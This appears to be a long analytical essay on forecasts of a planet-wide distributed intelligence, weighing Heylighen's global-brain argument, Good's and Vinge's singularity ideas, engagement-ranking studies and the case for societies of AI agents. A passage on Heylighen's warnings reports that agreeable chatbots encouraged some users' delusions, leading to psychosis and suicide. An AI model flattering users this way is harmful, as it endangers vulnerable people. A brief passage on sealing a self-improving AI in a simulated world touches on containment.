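# Claims that a globally distributed intelligence will far surpass what people can imagine, and the assumptions behind them

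## What the claim says and what it assumes

Some forecasters expect people, computers and AI agents to form one planet-wide problem-solving system within a few decades, with abilities far beyond anything we can now imagine. (An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, without instruction at each step.) The forecast has two main versions. In the older one, people and their machines together make up the system, which is usually called the global brain. In the newer one, the system is a society of a vast number of AI agents, and human thinking contributes little to it.

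The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, gives the boldest form of the older version. He expects an explosion of intelligence whose product "will not be centralized in a single AI system" but will spread across all people and artefacts on the Internet. He describes its powers using the attributes of God. Omniscience, in his "pragmatic" sense, means knowing everything needed to solve our problems. Omnipresence means being available anywhere at any time, and omnipotence means supplying whatever goods or services people want for almost nothing. Omnibenevolence means trying to make as many people as possible as happy as possible. These definitions are much more modest than the names suggest, but still extravagant.

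A HuffPost (2014) summary of Heylighen's paper gave the example of an automated drone network that could bring anyone whatever they want, almost at once and for almost nothing. For a fuller example, suppose a farmer finds an unfamiliar blight on her maize and photographs a leaf. Software compares the picture with readings from fields on three continents and sends the open questions to the forty people and several thousand programs most likely to answer them. Their replies lead to a treatment, a nearby factory makes it, and a drone drops it at the farm that afternoon. Nobody runs the operation, and nobody involved understands more than a piece of it. The forecast is that something like this will work for nearly any problem, including problems that no person or institution can solve today. Any such example understates the claim, because it leaves out the abilities we can't imagine, which would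 matter most.

### Distributed intelligence

The farmer relied on distributed intelligence, the technical term for problem-solving by many linked people or machines, with no single part doing or controlling the whole. Heylighen's *The Global Brain* similarly defines it as an ability that belongs to no single person or computer and emerges from coordinated interactions among many people and their technology. He points out that the brain also has no central controller, only neurons that sometimes support and sometimes compete with one another.

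The definition has two parts, physical spread and the absence of central control, and a system can meet one without the other. Wikipedia meets both, because millions of people write it and no editor-in-chief directs them. A chatbot that runs on ten thousand chips meets only the first, because one company decides what it does. The AI version of the claim often falls between these cases. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that a single artificial superintelligence might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. They choose not to draw a sharp line between an individual and a collective. That seems reasonable for forecasting abilities, but it leaves open whether many copies under one owner are a distributed intelligence or just a large machine.

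### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers often call the expected event "the singularity", a word with at least three meanings. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a formula breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0.

Growth can have a singularity too, but only if it is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises with size. Under exponential growth, something that doubles every ten years will be 1,024 times its starting size after a century, and it will still be finite after any number of centuries. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (ten years, then five, then two and a half), the total time never passes twenty years. The formula therefore fits infinitely many doublings into two decades and has no value at year twenty.

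Genewein and colleagues note that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, although people now use the word for almost any rapid take-off. They add that friction usually slows growth in real systems long before the critical date, and the growth curve flattens into an S-shape.

The second meaning is the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each gain in intelligence makes the next gain come sooner. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on until human intelligence was far behind. Good thought it more probable than not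 that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good (1962) had already imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back to something Good wrote in 1959.

Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements might shrink, so the word "explosion" adds an assumption to his argument. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twenty points, however many generations follow. A runaway requires that the gains hold up, or that they come faster than they shrink. His argument also doesn't require a single machine. A network of people and computers that is good at solving problems could work on building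 better networks, and the same logic would apply.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "singularity" its third meaning, a horizon in time beyond which present trends no longer let us predict. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected us to reach this horizon, "a point where our models must be discarded", once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. He reported that science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computing, about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

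An intelligence explosion could level off without anything becoming infinite. The world could also reach a prediction horizon without an intelligence explosion, if it became too complicated to forecast. Vinge called the coming change "an exponential runaway", but exponential growth has no mathematical singularity. Evidence for one meaning of "singularity" is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others, and many arguments switch between them.

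Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The network route is a short version of the global brain claim. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was very likely easier than building pure AI, since it starts from minds that already work. He wrote that the Internet, as a joint human and machine tool, "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

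Vinge's evidence for this was thin. He pointed to USENET, an early system of online discussion groups, and supposed that the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity without the "group mind" that helped administrators to run them. USENET did let strangers pool what they knew, but that is far from a network waking up. The metaphor also suggests consciousness, which the forecast does not need, since a system could solve problems far beyond us without being conscious. Vinge did at least give dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the forecast might fail. If nobody could automate hardware design, hardware progress would level off, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

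### Where the claim falls among the forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system might far exceed us. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, "but much faster". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform every existing thinking system across a wide range of fields. Vinge had earlier separated speed from quality by asking whether a dog whose mind ran much faster would ever reach a human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years.

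Both versions of the forecast describe a collective superintelligence, so a planetary network would have to vastly outdo what groups achieve now. Beating one clever person, which was Good's test, would not be enough, because groups already think better than individuals at many things. These groups include firms, gossip networks, academic communities and humankind as a whole, all examples of collective intelligence that *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) takes from Bostrom. Genewein and colleagues give rough figures for a similar standard for artificial superintelligence. Their system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time.

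Collectives are also weak at tasks that are hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, says they are especially good at tasks that people can split into parts and complete in parallel, and that they can be improved by adding members or organising them better. In the guide's example, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the Internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching for it would find it only a little sooner than one. Similarly, according to *Are corporations superintelligent*, a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees will write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at a second per move.

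This creates a difficulty for the forecast. People who speak of an intelligence beyond imagination usually mean one of higher quality, with thoughts we could not have, but a collective primarily produces more thoughts of the kind we already have. Bostrom connects the two by arguing that a superintelligence of any one form could, over time, develop the technology to create the others. Yorick Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College, called that "an odd conclusion". But it may be right, since large research communities do invent tools that no single member could have built. Anyone who argues that a bigger network will become an unimaginable intelligence needs some such step, and the argument depends mostly on it.

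### Where the idea came from

Hopes for a planetary mind are older than the computer, and *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, by Heylighen, traces several of them. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone could consult. He thought it would lead to world peace. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest whose major works appeared only after his death in 1955, wrote of a "noosphere", a global web of thought and communication in which humanity would become "a single vast grain of thought". In 1977 the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin came closer to a mechanism with the metasystem transition, in which separate units join into a higher-level unit, as cells did when they formed animals. He predicted that people would join in the same way, through direct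 connections between their nervous systems. Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, introduced the phrase "global brain" in 1982. He argued partly that a brain has about ten billion neurons and the Earth would soon have about ten billion people, so a new level of organisation should appear. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress later made the same argument. Heylighen does not oppose the idea of a global brain, but he calls this a coarse analogy and notes that the accepted count of neurons has since risen to a hundred billion. Wells's language is still in use, and the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) opens a paper on the global brain with his promise of a "new all-human cerebrum".

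In Heylighen's account, none of these thinkers relied on machines that improve themselves. That idea comes from Good. The present-day claim combines the planetary network of the earlier tradition with Good's runaway self-improvement, so its argument needs premises from both.

### The argument in steps

Few proponents set their reasoning out formally. Put as charitably as possible, it runs like this:

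1. One network will reach most minds and much of the physical world.
2. Connecting more minds solves harder problems.
3. Each gain in ability makes the next gain come sooner.
4. No limit binds before the result is vastly beyond us.

Therefore, a distributed intelligence will surpass what we can imagine.

In the first premise, reach means how many people, machines, data sources and physical processes a network connects, and how much each can send and receive. Physical processes matter because a treatment for blight has to be manufactured and delivered as well as invented. Heylighen's chapter *Distributed Intelligence Technologies* lists the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections) and the smart electricity grid among the supporting technologies. If this premise fails, a superintelligence may still appear, but it will be local, perhaps owned by one company.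 The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats local and distributed intelligence explosions as separate possibilities for a similar reason.

The second premise depends on aggregation, which combines many separate contributions into one better answer. Without it, a larger network would carry more messages and solve more problems as difficult as those it solves now, but it would not be any better at solving harder ones.

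If the third premise fails, abilities may keep growing, but at a steady or slowing pace. People would have time to get used to each stage before the next, and the forecast could no longer include the word "soon". Genewein and colleagues weigh what AI adds to research against the rising effort that each further advance requires. They warn that it is hard to measure which is greater in the early stages, when the answer would be most useful.

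If the fourth premise fails, growth would follow an S-shaped curve, and whether the claim holds would depend on the level at which the curve flattens. One possible cause is a bottleneck, a step that cannot be sped up by adding more of the other inputs. A crop trial, for example, takes a growing season however many minds are working on it. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI collectives would stall near the human level. They are equally firm that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because any intelligent system is subject to the limits of physics and computation. Heylighen's pragmatic omniscience could still be possible within those limits, since it covers only the knowledge needed to solve our problems. His claim of omnipotence is harder to defend because it extends to "any product or service".

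Some of the premises could also be true without the others. The first two alone, if true to a high enough degree, would yield a collective superintelligence that took centuries to mature. The third could hold inside a single laboratory with no planetary network. Even if all four are true, they imply only a system vastly more capable than we are. The word "imagine" appears only in the conclusion, so the argument is incomplete until someone explains what would make an ability impossible to imagine and why a very great ability would qualify.

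## The case for a global brain made of people and machines

Francis Heylighen has argued for the older version of the forecast since the 1990s, probably more fully than anyone else. He works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where his research centre used a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation to set up a Global Brain Institute, according to CLEA's *global brain and the future information society*. His argument starts with natural selection and doesn't require anyone to plan the result.

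### From efficiency to a planetary network

When firms, farms or religions compete, the one that gets more from the same effort has an advantage, and its rivals have to copy it or fail. In the 2007 paper *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen concludes that competition pushes every technology towards doing more with less. He calls this trend ephemeralization, a term from the American designer Buckminster Fuller. His examples include the real price of food, which fell by 75 per cent in half a century, and the speed of long-distance messages, which rose about 100 billion times between the mounted courier and the fibre-optic cable. The direction of the trend is hardly in doubt, but the second figure exaggerates its size, because it compares a single letter from the courier's bag with a cable that thousands of people share.

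Heylighen uses "friction" for anything that wastes effort between a cause and its effect, from bad roads to garbled messages. Friction does the most damage in long chains. A story that passes from a neighbour to his aunt to her hairdresser loses details at every telling, while a forwarded email arrives intact. If each link in a chain passes on 90 per cent of what it receives, only a tenth of the original is left after 22 links. At 99 per cent, the same loss takes 229 links, so a modest improvement at every step lets an idea or an action travel about ten times as far.

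Heylighen admits that physical friction can fall only so far, because feeding people, moving things and building things always take some matter and energy. Information, however, isn't used up when it is copied. He sees no clear limit to how far the losses from poor communication and conflict can fall, so his argument relies mostly on reducing them.

Easier contact also brings strangers together, and at first they mostly get in each other's way. Heylighen's solution is stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment, which biologists first observed in social insects such as termites. When an animal tramples a path through tall grass, the next one can follow it more easily and tramples it further. A good path appears, although neither animal meant to help the other. Eventually the paths have more influence on the animals than the reverse. In Heylighen's terms, the medium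 has become a mediator, and he expects the Internet to become one too.

Some traces only rank what already exists, which Heylighen calls quantitative stigmergy. Ants leave scent on a trail that led to food, so more ants take it and leave more scent. Google's PageRank works similarly with links. A web page's score comes from the pages that link to it, each of which divides its own score among its links. People add links for their own reasons, and together they produce a ranking that helps others search. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen had designed a further scheme in which the web would strengthen the links people travelled most and weaken the rest, much as a brain does with its connections. By 2007 nobody had applied it to the web as a whole, though search engines and social media feeds have since made heavy use of clicks.

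Qualitative stigmergy creates something new, as when wasps add cells to a half-built nest. Heylighen's main example of it is Wikipedia. A few dozen people from different countries might work on a typical article without ever meeting, each responding only to the text the others left. These editors tend to keep good passages and remove bad ones.

These are real successes, and Wikipedia would have sounded far-fetched before it existed. But Wikipedia's editors don't coordinate only through traces in the text. They also argue on discussion pages, and over the years they have built up rules, administrators and an arbitration committee. PageRank worked best before people tried to manipulate it. Once a high rank was worth money, businesses began to buy links. Reinforcement can go wrong even without cheating, because people find a popular page more often and so link to it more often, whether or not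 a better one exists. Heylighen concedes part of this, writing that the Internet grew too quickly to develop efficient institutions, and that a valuable discovery posted online is more likely to be buried under less relevant material than to change the world.

The last step in Heylighen's argument is a feedback loop. People can use and improve whatever others leave in the medium, and some of them improve the medium itself, so later ideas spread faster. He borrows growth equations that reach infinity around 2040, but he doesn't rely much on the date. He takes the acceleration as a sign that Turchin's metasystem transition is approaching. The new higher-level unit would include all of humanity, its technology and most of the surrounding ecosystems. It would function at a level of intelligence "that we at present simply cannot imagine".

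That conclusion goes well beyond the steps before it. A society could innovate very quickly without becoming more integrated, because its members could remain rivals. Heylighen's conclusion follows only if the traces organise people as well as inform them, which has happened on Wikipedia but hardly at all in, for example, world trade policy.

### The four attributes in daily life

*Return to Eden?*, the paper that compares the global brain's powers with God's, describes life after the transition. The HuffPost summary lists the technologies this would rely on. Omniscience would come from AI, online courses and the semantic web, a form of the web that programs can reason about. Everyone would have an assistant that knew what they knew and what they still needed to learn. Omnipresence would come from cloud computing, wearable devices and sensors in everyday objects, which would detect a fire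 or a murder at once, or prevent it. Omnipotence would come from home machines that could make food, organs or vehicles at negligible cost.

The mechanisms for omnibenevolence are education, abundance and more contact between cultures. The reasoning is that educated and prosperous people who know about others tend to be less violent. The HuffPost summary calls omnibenevolence the hardest of the four attributes to justify with mechanisms. It is also the only one that describes what the system would want rather than what it could do.

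By 2026 the personal assistant is the closest of these predictions to existing. Machines that make organs at home do not exist, and omnipotence is also the attribute most constrained by the physical limits that Heylighen acknowledged in 2007. He expected all four attributes within a few decades, and that period has not ended.

### Why a sealed machine should get stuck

If a network of people can improve itself, an AI might do so too, and much faster. The philosopher David Chalmers defended Good's argument for such runaway self-improvement in 2010. As a precaution, he discussed keeping the machine in a simulated world, sealed off from ours. Heylighen replied in 2012, in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, that such a closed system would soon stop improving.

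Heylighen illustrates this with square roots. Starting from 100 and pressing a calculator's square-root key repeatedly gives 10, then 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and 1.15, approaching 1. The square root of 1 is 1, and mathematicians call a value that an operation leaves unchanged a fixed point. He also uses the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and can make them run faster. Applied to itself, a compiler might become 2 times faster in the first round, 1.3 times faster in the second and 1.1 times faster in the third, for a total of 2.86 times its original speed. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate, its speed will level off at about three times the original. Real compilers can stop improving even sooner. When the widely used compiler GCC compiles itself repeatedly, the third version should be identical to the second, and its developers compare the two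 to check for errors.

Neither illustration proves that closed systems must stall. Press the squaring key instead, and 100 becomes 10,000 and then 100 million without any outside help. The outcome depends on the function that the system applies to itself. A compiler keeps reusing the same list of tricks, while Chalmers's machine was meant to invent new ones. So Heylighen needs a further premise, which is that intelligence grows through contact with the world and that thinking harder about old data yields less and less. I find no difficulty

 

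with that in medicine or farming, where somebody has to run the trial. It is much weaker in mathematics, where the axioms already imply answers that nobody has worked out.

Openness doesn't guarantee continued growth either. Imagine a network that takes the square root of what it has in every round and then adds 100 units of fresh information. It will settle at about 110.5 instead of 1, and stay there for as long as information keeps arriving at that rate. The square root is a severe rule, and with a gentler one the network would settle higher or perhaps not at all. Still, a steady supply of new information can move a fixed point without removing it. To keep growing under such a rule, the network needs an ever larger supply or better ways of using it. Heylighen has compared a closed machine with an open network, but an AI could also be open, with sensors, laboratories and users, and would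 benefit from the same improvements.

The network's supply of contributors might stop growing. Heylighen borrows a model in which more people make more discoveries, and he accepts that it breaks down in the 1960s, when families began to get smaller. He suggests that growth has shifted to "human potential", meaning health, education and wealth, but admits that this is hard to quantify. AI agents could also join the network as contributors, but the growth would then come from them, and his argument would start to become one for a society of AI agents.

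### What language models did to the argument

In 2012 Heylighen also expected that stand-alone AI would not close the gap with the networked collective. Whether he was right depends on what counts as the network. If it includes every AI that people use, no AI can overtake it, because the network can always use its most capable member. His expectation would then hold however capable AI became, so comparing AI with the rest of the network is more informative.

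On that comparison, AI has closed the gap in some areas. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, grants that chatbots draw on immensely more knowledge than any individual has. AI systems have also settled mathematical conjectures that the whole profession had left open. Heylighen answers that mathematics is a closed world, where extra computing power helps a great deal. For open-ended research, he cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents did significantly worse than people, even with plenty of computing power. The distinction is sensible, but it implies that a machine can make very substantial progress without fresh data when the subject allows it.

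He also points out that the models learned from the network. Billions of people spent millennia testing ideas and condensing them into text, and the recent jump in AI came from training on that text. Since most of it has now been used, he expects further training on it to bring diminishing returns. He is right about this history, and the models could not have been built without the web. But a trained model can run on one company's computers without the millions of people who wrote its training data, just as a doctor can go on treating patients after her medical school closes. The network's role in building AI therefore doesn't support the forecast that AI on its own would stay behind.

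AI may even weaken the network. Each member could become more capable while adding less to the record they all share. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed after training. As Heylighen notes, a conversation with one user therefore doesn't affect the answers another user gets. So someone who solves a problem in a private chat leaves nothing for strangers to build on, unless the company later trains a model on the conversation. On a public forum, the same exchange would have been stigmergy, because others could have built on it.

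Heylighen's conclusion has changed less than his view of AI. He accepts that AI can make its own software more efficient, but doubts this will bring a revolutionary increase in intelligence. He still thinks a Global Brain is more likely, in which people and AI exchange data and suggestions and make up for each other's limitations.

However, Heylighen now argues that markets, societies and the weather are too uncertain for extra reasoning to help much, because reliable information about them is limited. He writes that no system could predict which individual will commit which crime at which moment. He directs this argument against fears of an all-powerful AI, but it applies equally to the omniscience promised in *Return to Eden?* and to the idea of a network that prevents murders.

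### Can a network aim at everyone's good?

Ephemeralization gives no reason to expect omnibenevolence. It makes competitors better at getting whatever the competition rewards, and Heylighen's examples include selling soft drinks. A benevolent network would need some way to find out what is good for people and to favor it even when something else would win the competition.

In 2015, Heylighen and his institute were developing a computer model in which simulated people and devices pass problems and opportunities to one another. A link grows stronger whenever an agent benefits from what it receives through that link. The model can work this way because a programmer can define the benefit, but real platforms have only records of clicks, replies and time spent. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms' income depends on attention because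 advertising pays for them.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well such records match what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. The participants then answered questions about each post, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

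Twitter's selection did better overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary). Among political posts it did worse, by 0.18. Milli and colleagues also found that the people whose posts it selected seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and that the posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents afterwards, by 0.17. Engagement is therefore some evidence of what people want, but it is least reliable in politics, where a benevolent network would badly need such evidence.

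Asking people directly what they wanted to see helped only up to a point. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same twenty or so posts by each person's stated preferences, the top ten were less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed at about the same level, so each reader would get a more pleasant feed that was still hostile to the other side. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts did better on both counts, but the preference for less hostility then came from the researchers rather than the readers.

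The study is limited because it covers a single moment, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and twenty posts is a small set to choose from. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on polarisation over periods of up to three months. The Twitter study's results are better evidence of which posts the ranking selects than of its long-term effects on people.

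People's deeper values may be a fairer test than their wishes about single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about values such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the same values in their feeds. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order of priorities, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted scored −0.15, so it tended to promote values its users cared about less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was very slightly above zero.

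Likes and reposts revealed people's values much better than replies did. Likes and reposts scored between 0.22 and 0.41, while replies scored −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. Their data included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

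In recent work, Heylighen invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Animals also rely on stand-ins for what is good for them, such as sweetness for nourishment. But evolution has given them many, including pain, fear and disgust, which keep one another in check. Stand-ins correct one another only if they go wrong in different ways. In 2023 Twitter's ranking combined ten kinds of engagement, but all ten measured some reaction to a post.

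Heylighen sees language models as another possible source of shared values. He argues that they absorb values along with knowledge, because most authors write things that their readers will find morally acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word like "wrong". Values learned this way are closer to what people profess than to what they click on, which may well be an improvement. But people who agree about murder still disagree about taxes, borders and religion, and a model trained on all sides can describe these disputes without settling them. In Heylighen's account, a model also takes its goals from its users, so rival users would use equally helpful models against each other.

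Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ* describes a network that no person, organisation or computer controls, yet a single company decides how much a reply counts on X. Cadell Last, who did research in Heylighen's group, discusses the politics of ownership in his book *Global Brain Singularity* (2020). He expects the singularity to happen across society and its technology instead of inside a single machine. In a passage in P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, he objects to a talk that Bostrom gave at the United Nations, arguing that Bostrom's exclusive focus on the dangers of AI leads to control by centralised elites. Last prefers open access and distributed mechanisms that go beyond the state. His worry about elites is reasonable, but taking control of the ranking away from one company would not make its users' values agree, and someone would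 still have to decide how much each reply counts.

*The Global Superorganism*, another of Heylighen's 2007 papers, predicted a global consensus about values and standards in the coming decades. Almost twenty years later, there is little sign of one. One possible reason is that people's interests overlap only in part, which weakens the comparison with cells. An animal's cells descend from a single egg and share nearly all their genes, so they have little to compete over. A network could still become extremely intelligent without aiming at everyone's good, but conflict would take away some of its ability, and Heylighen was counting on the network to remove that kind of friction.

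### The dangers he names

Heylighen doesn't expect a smooth transition. In *Return to Eden?*, he warns of failures that cascade through a tightly connected world, and of "psychological parasites", ideas that spread while detaching people from reality. He also fears that a passive life will make people lose their abilities, and that rapid change will provoke a conservative backlash. He says nobody can predict the exact impact of such disturbances, because small causes in this kind of system can have large effects.

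The fall in friction leads directly to cascading failures. If each failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, one failure leads to an expected total of two, including the first. The expected total rises to ten at an average of 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99, and it has no limit at 1. The low losses that let a good idea spread through hundreds of links will also let a software fault spread that far. Engineers can add barriers and spare capacity, but these bring back some of the friction and expense that ephemeralization was supposed to eliminate.

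Later events support the warning about parasites. Heylighen reports that chatbots whose training makes them agreeable have encouraged some users' delusions, sometimes leading to psychosis and suicide. The loss of abilities would harm the network as well as its members, because the network relies on people to test ideas against the world and notice when a machine is wrong.

Heylighen's precautions include a "global immune system". This is straightforward for computer viruses, because almost everyone agrees that they are harmful and software can look for them. Ideas are much harder to police. People may disagree about whether a religion or political movement is a psychological parasite, so an immune system against such parasites would need an authority to identify them, yet Heylighen describes the network as having no central controller. He also favours guardrails that make AI systems refuse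 harmful requests, and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness.

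## The case for a society of AI agents

Heylighen expected people to supply most of his network's new knowledge, but in the newer version of the forecast, AI agents do most of the work. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a Google research team, argue for this version in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short article for the journal *Science*. They write that the usual picture of the singularity, in which a single mind improves itself until it is godlike, is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

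Evans and colleagues start their argument with history. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to work out the whole of it again. Writing, law and bureaucracy went further, so that a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. In their view, each leap came from a new social unit rather than from better individual brains. Language models continue the series, because developers train them on what people have written to and for each other. Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next leap to come from people and agents working together, with eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents forming an intelligence that grows "like a city".

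At its best, this argument accounts for the gains in ability that come from organisation, which Good's argument leaves out. Chemists today are not born cleverer than chemists in 1700, but they can do far more because they have journals, instruments, suppliers and colleagues. Organisation might do as much for AI agents, even if the models themselves stopped improving.

### Were the earlier leaps social?

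The claim is hard to dispute for writing and institutions. Human brains have hardly changed since the first scribes five thousand years ago, so something else must explain what people have achieved since then.

The evidence on primates is more mixed. Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence grew with group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat, but Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, found that diet also affected brain size. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but no better on a non-social one, which is a problem for the claim that general intelligence comes from social life.

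Further back, changes in individual brains clearly mattered. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) identifies five major transitions in animal cognition, all of them changes in how information moves through a single nervous system. A flatworm's brain mostly passes signals one way, from the senses to the muscles. An insect's brain feeds its output back into earlier stages, so the insect can keep something in memory and connect events separated in time. The human leaps also needed brains that could learn a language, so baboons could not have made them even with a library. Since better minds and better organisation have both mattered, the history gives no reason to expect AI to advance only through organisation.

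Evans and colleagues also compare the coming change to the major evolutionary transitions, such as the merger of simple cells into the complex cells of plants and animals. Many biologists now count a change as a major transition only if formerly independent units join into a new individual. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) point out in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the step to human societies with language does not meet this test. Rainey (2023) explains what a new individual needs in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Honeybee colonies, for example, differ from one another, produce daughter colonies and pass on their traits, so natural selection can act on whole colonies. This is much harder to show for human societies, let alone cities. Some transitions that do qualify have produced no great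 intelligence, such as the one that led to the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony of small animals that is on the list Mills and colleagues use.

Nobody can predict a date from this history either. Mills and colleagues looked at five steps often proposed as essential to human origins, from the first life to our own species, and the gaps between them range from about half a billion to 1.4 billion years. Language seems to have evolved within the six million years or so since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and writing is about five thousand years old. The apparent acceleration depends heavily on which events one picks, and there are few to pick from. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry's updated list of major transitions, which includes language, has only seven entries, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*. Mills and colleagues add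 that an ancient step that looks unique may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out and leaving no trace. So we don't know how often a new kind of unit forms and then dies out.

Rainey thinks that people and AI could begin a true transition soon. Children would inherit copies of the software on their parents' AI devices, and selection would act on person and device as a pair. To illustrate how selection can bind separate partners together, Rainey describes an experiment with mixed communities of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours the experimenters bred only from the half of the communities closest to an equal mix. After 35 rounds both colours survived, whereas green took over when the experimenters picked communities at random. The 35 rounds took 70 days, but 35 human generations of 25 years each would take 875 years. AI agents can copy themselves in minutes, so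 only the parts of a mixed society without people will evolve quickly.

### Splitting a problem among copies

The ability to copy themselves is also what most distinguishes agents from the members of any earlier society. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that meets a hard problem, makes copies of itself, gives each copy a piece of the problem and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same with its own piece, and the extra copies disappear when they finish.

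Suppose a job would take one agent a thousand hours. The agent makes ten copies of itself, each copy makes ten more, and each of those makes another ten, which gives a thousand copies at the bottom an hour's work each. If merging their results takes three rounds of an hour each, the job is done in about four hours instead of six weeks. No company could hire a thousand people who already knew everything about the problem and let them go the same day. But if a tenth of the job has to be done in strict order, that part still takes a hundred hours, however many copies there are.

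Copies of one model are also likely to share its mistakes. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) notes that researchers dispute how much, if anything, agents gain from talking to each other. The *Science* article offers only "embryonic glimpses" of a working agent society, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### Several minds, or one model with a useful habit?

Evans and colleagues believe that a small society already exists inside some individual models, relying on an experiment that two of them helped to run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, including a close relative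 of each reasoning model. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four "conversational behaviours" in every chain of thought: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

The reasoning models' chains of thought contained much more internal debate. Among chains of similar length, R1's were 34.5 percentage points more likely than those of its non-reasoning counterpart to include questions followed by answers, and 21.3 points more likely to include a change of perspective. For QwQ, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. On one chemistry problem, R1's chain included an objection that it was treating the wrong molecule as benzene, while its counterpart's went directly to a wrong answer.

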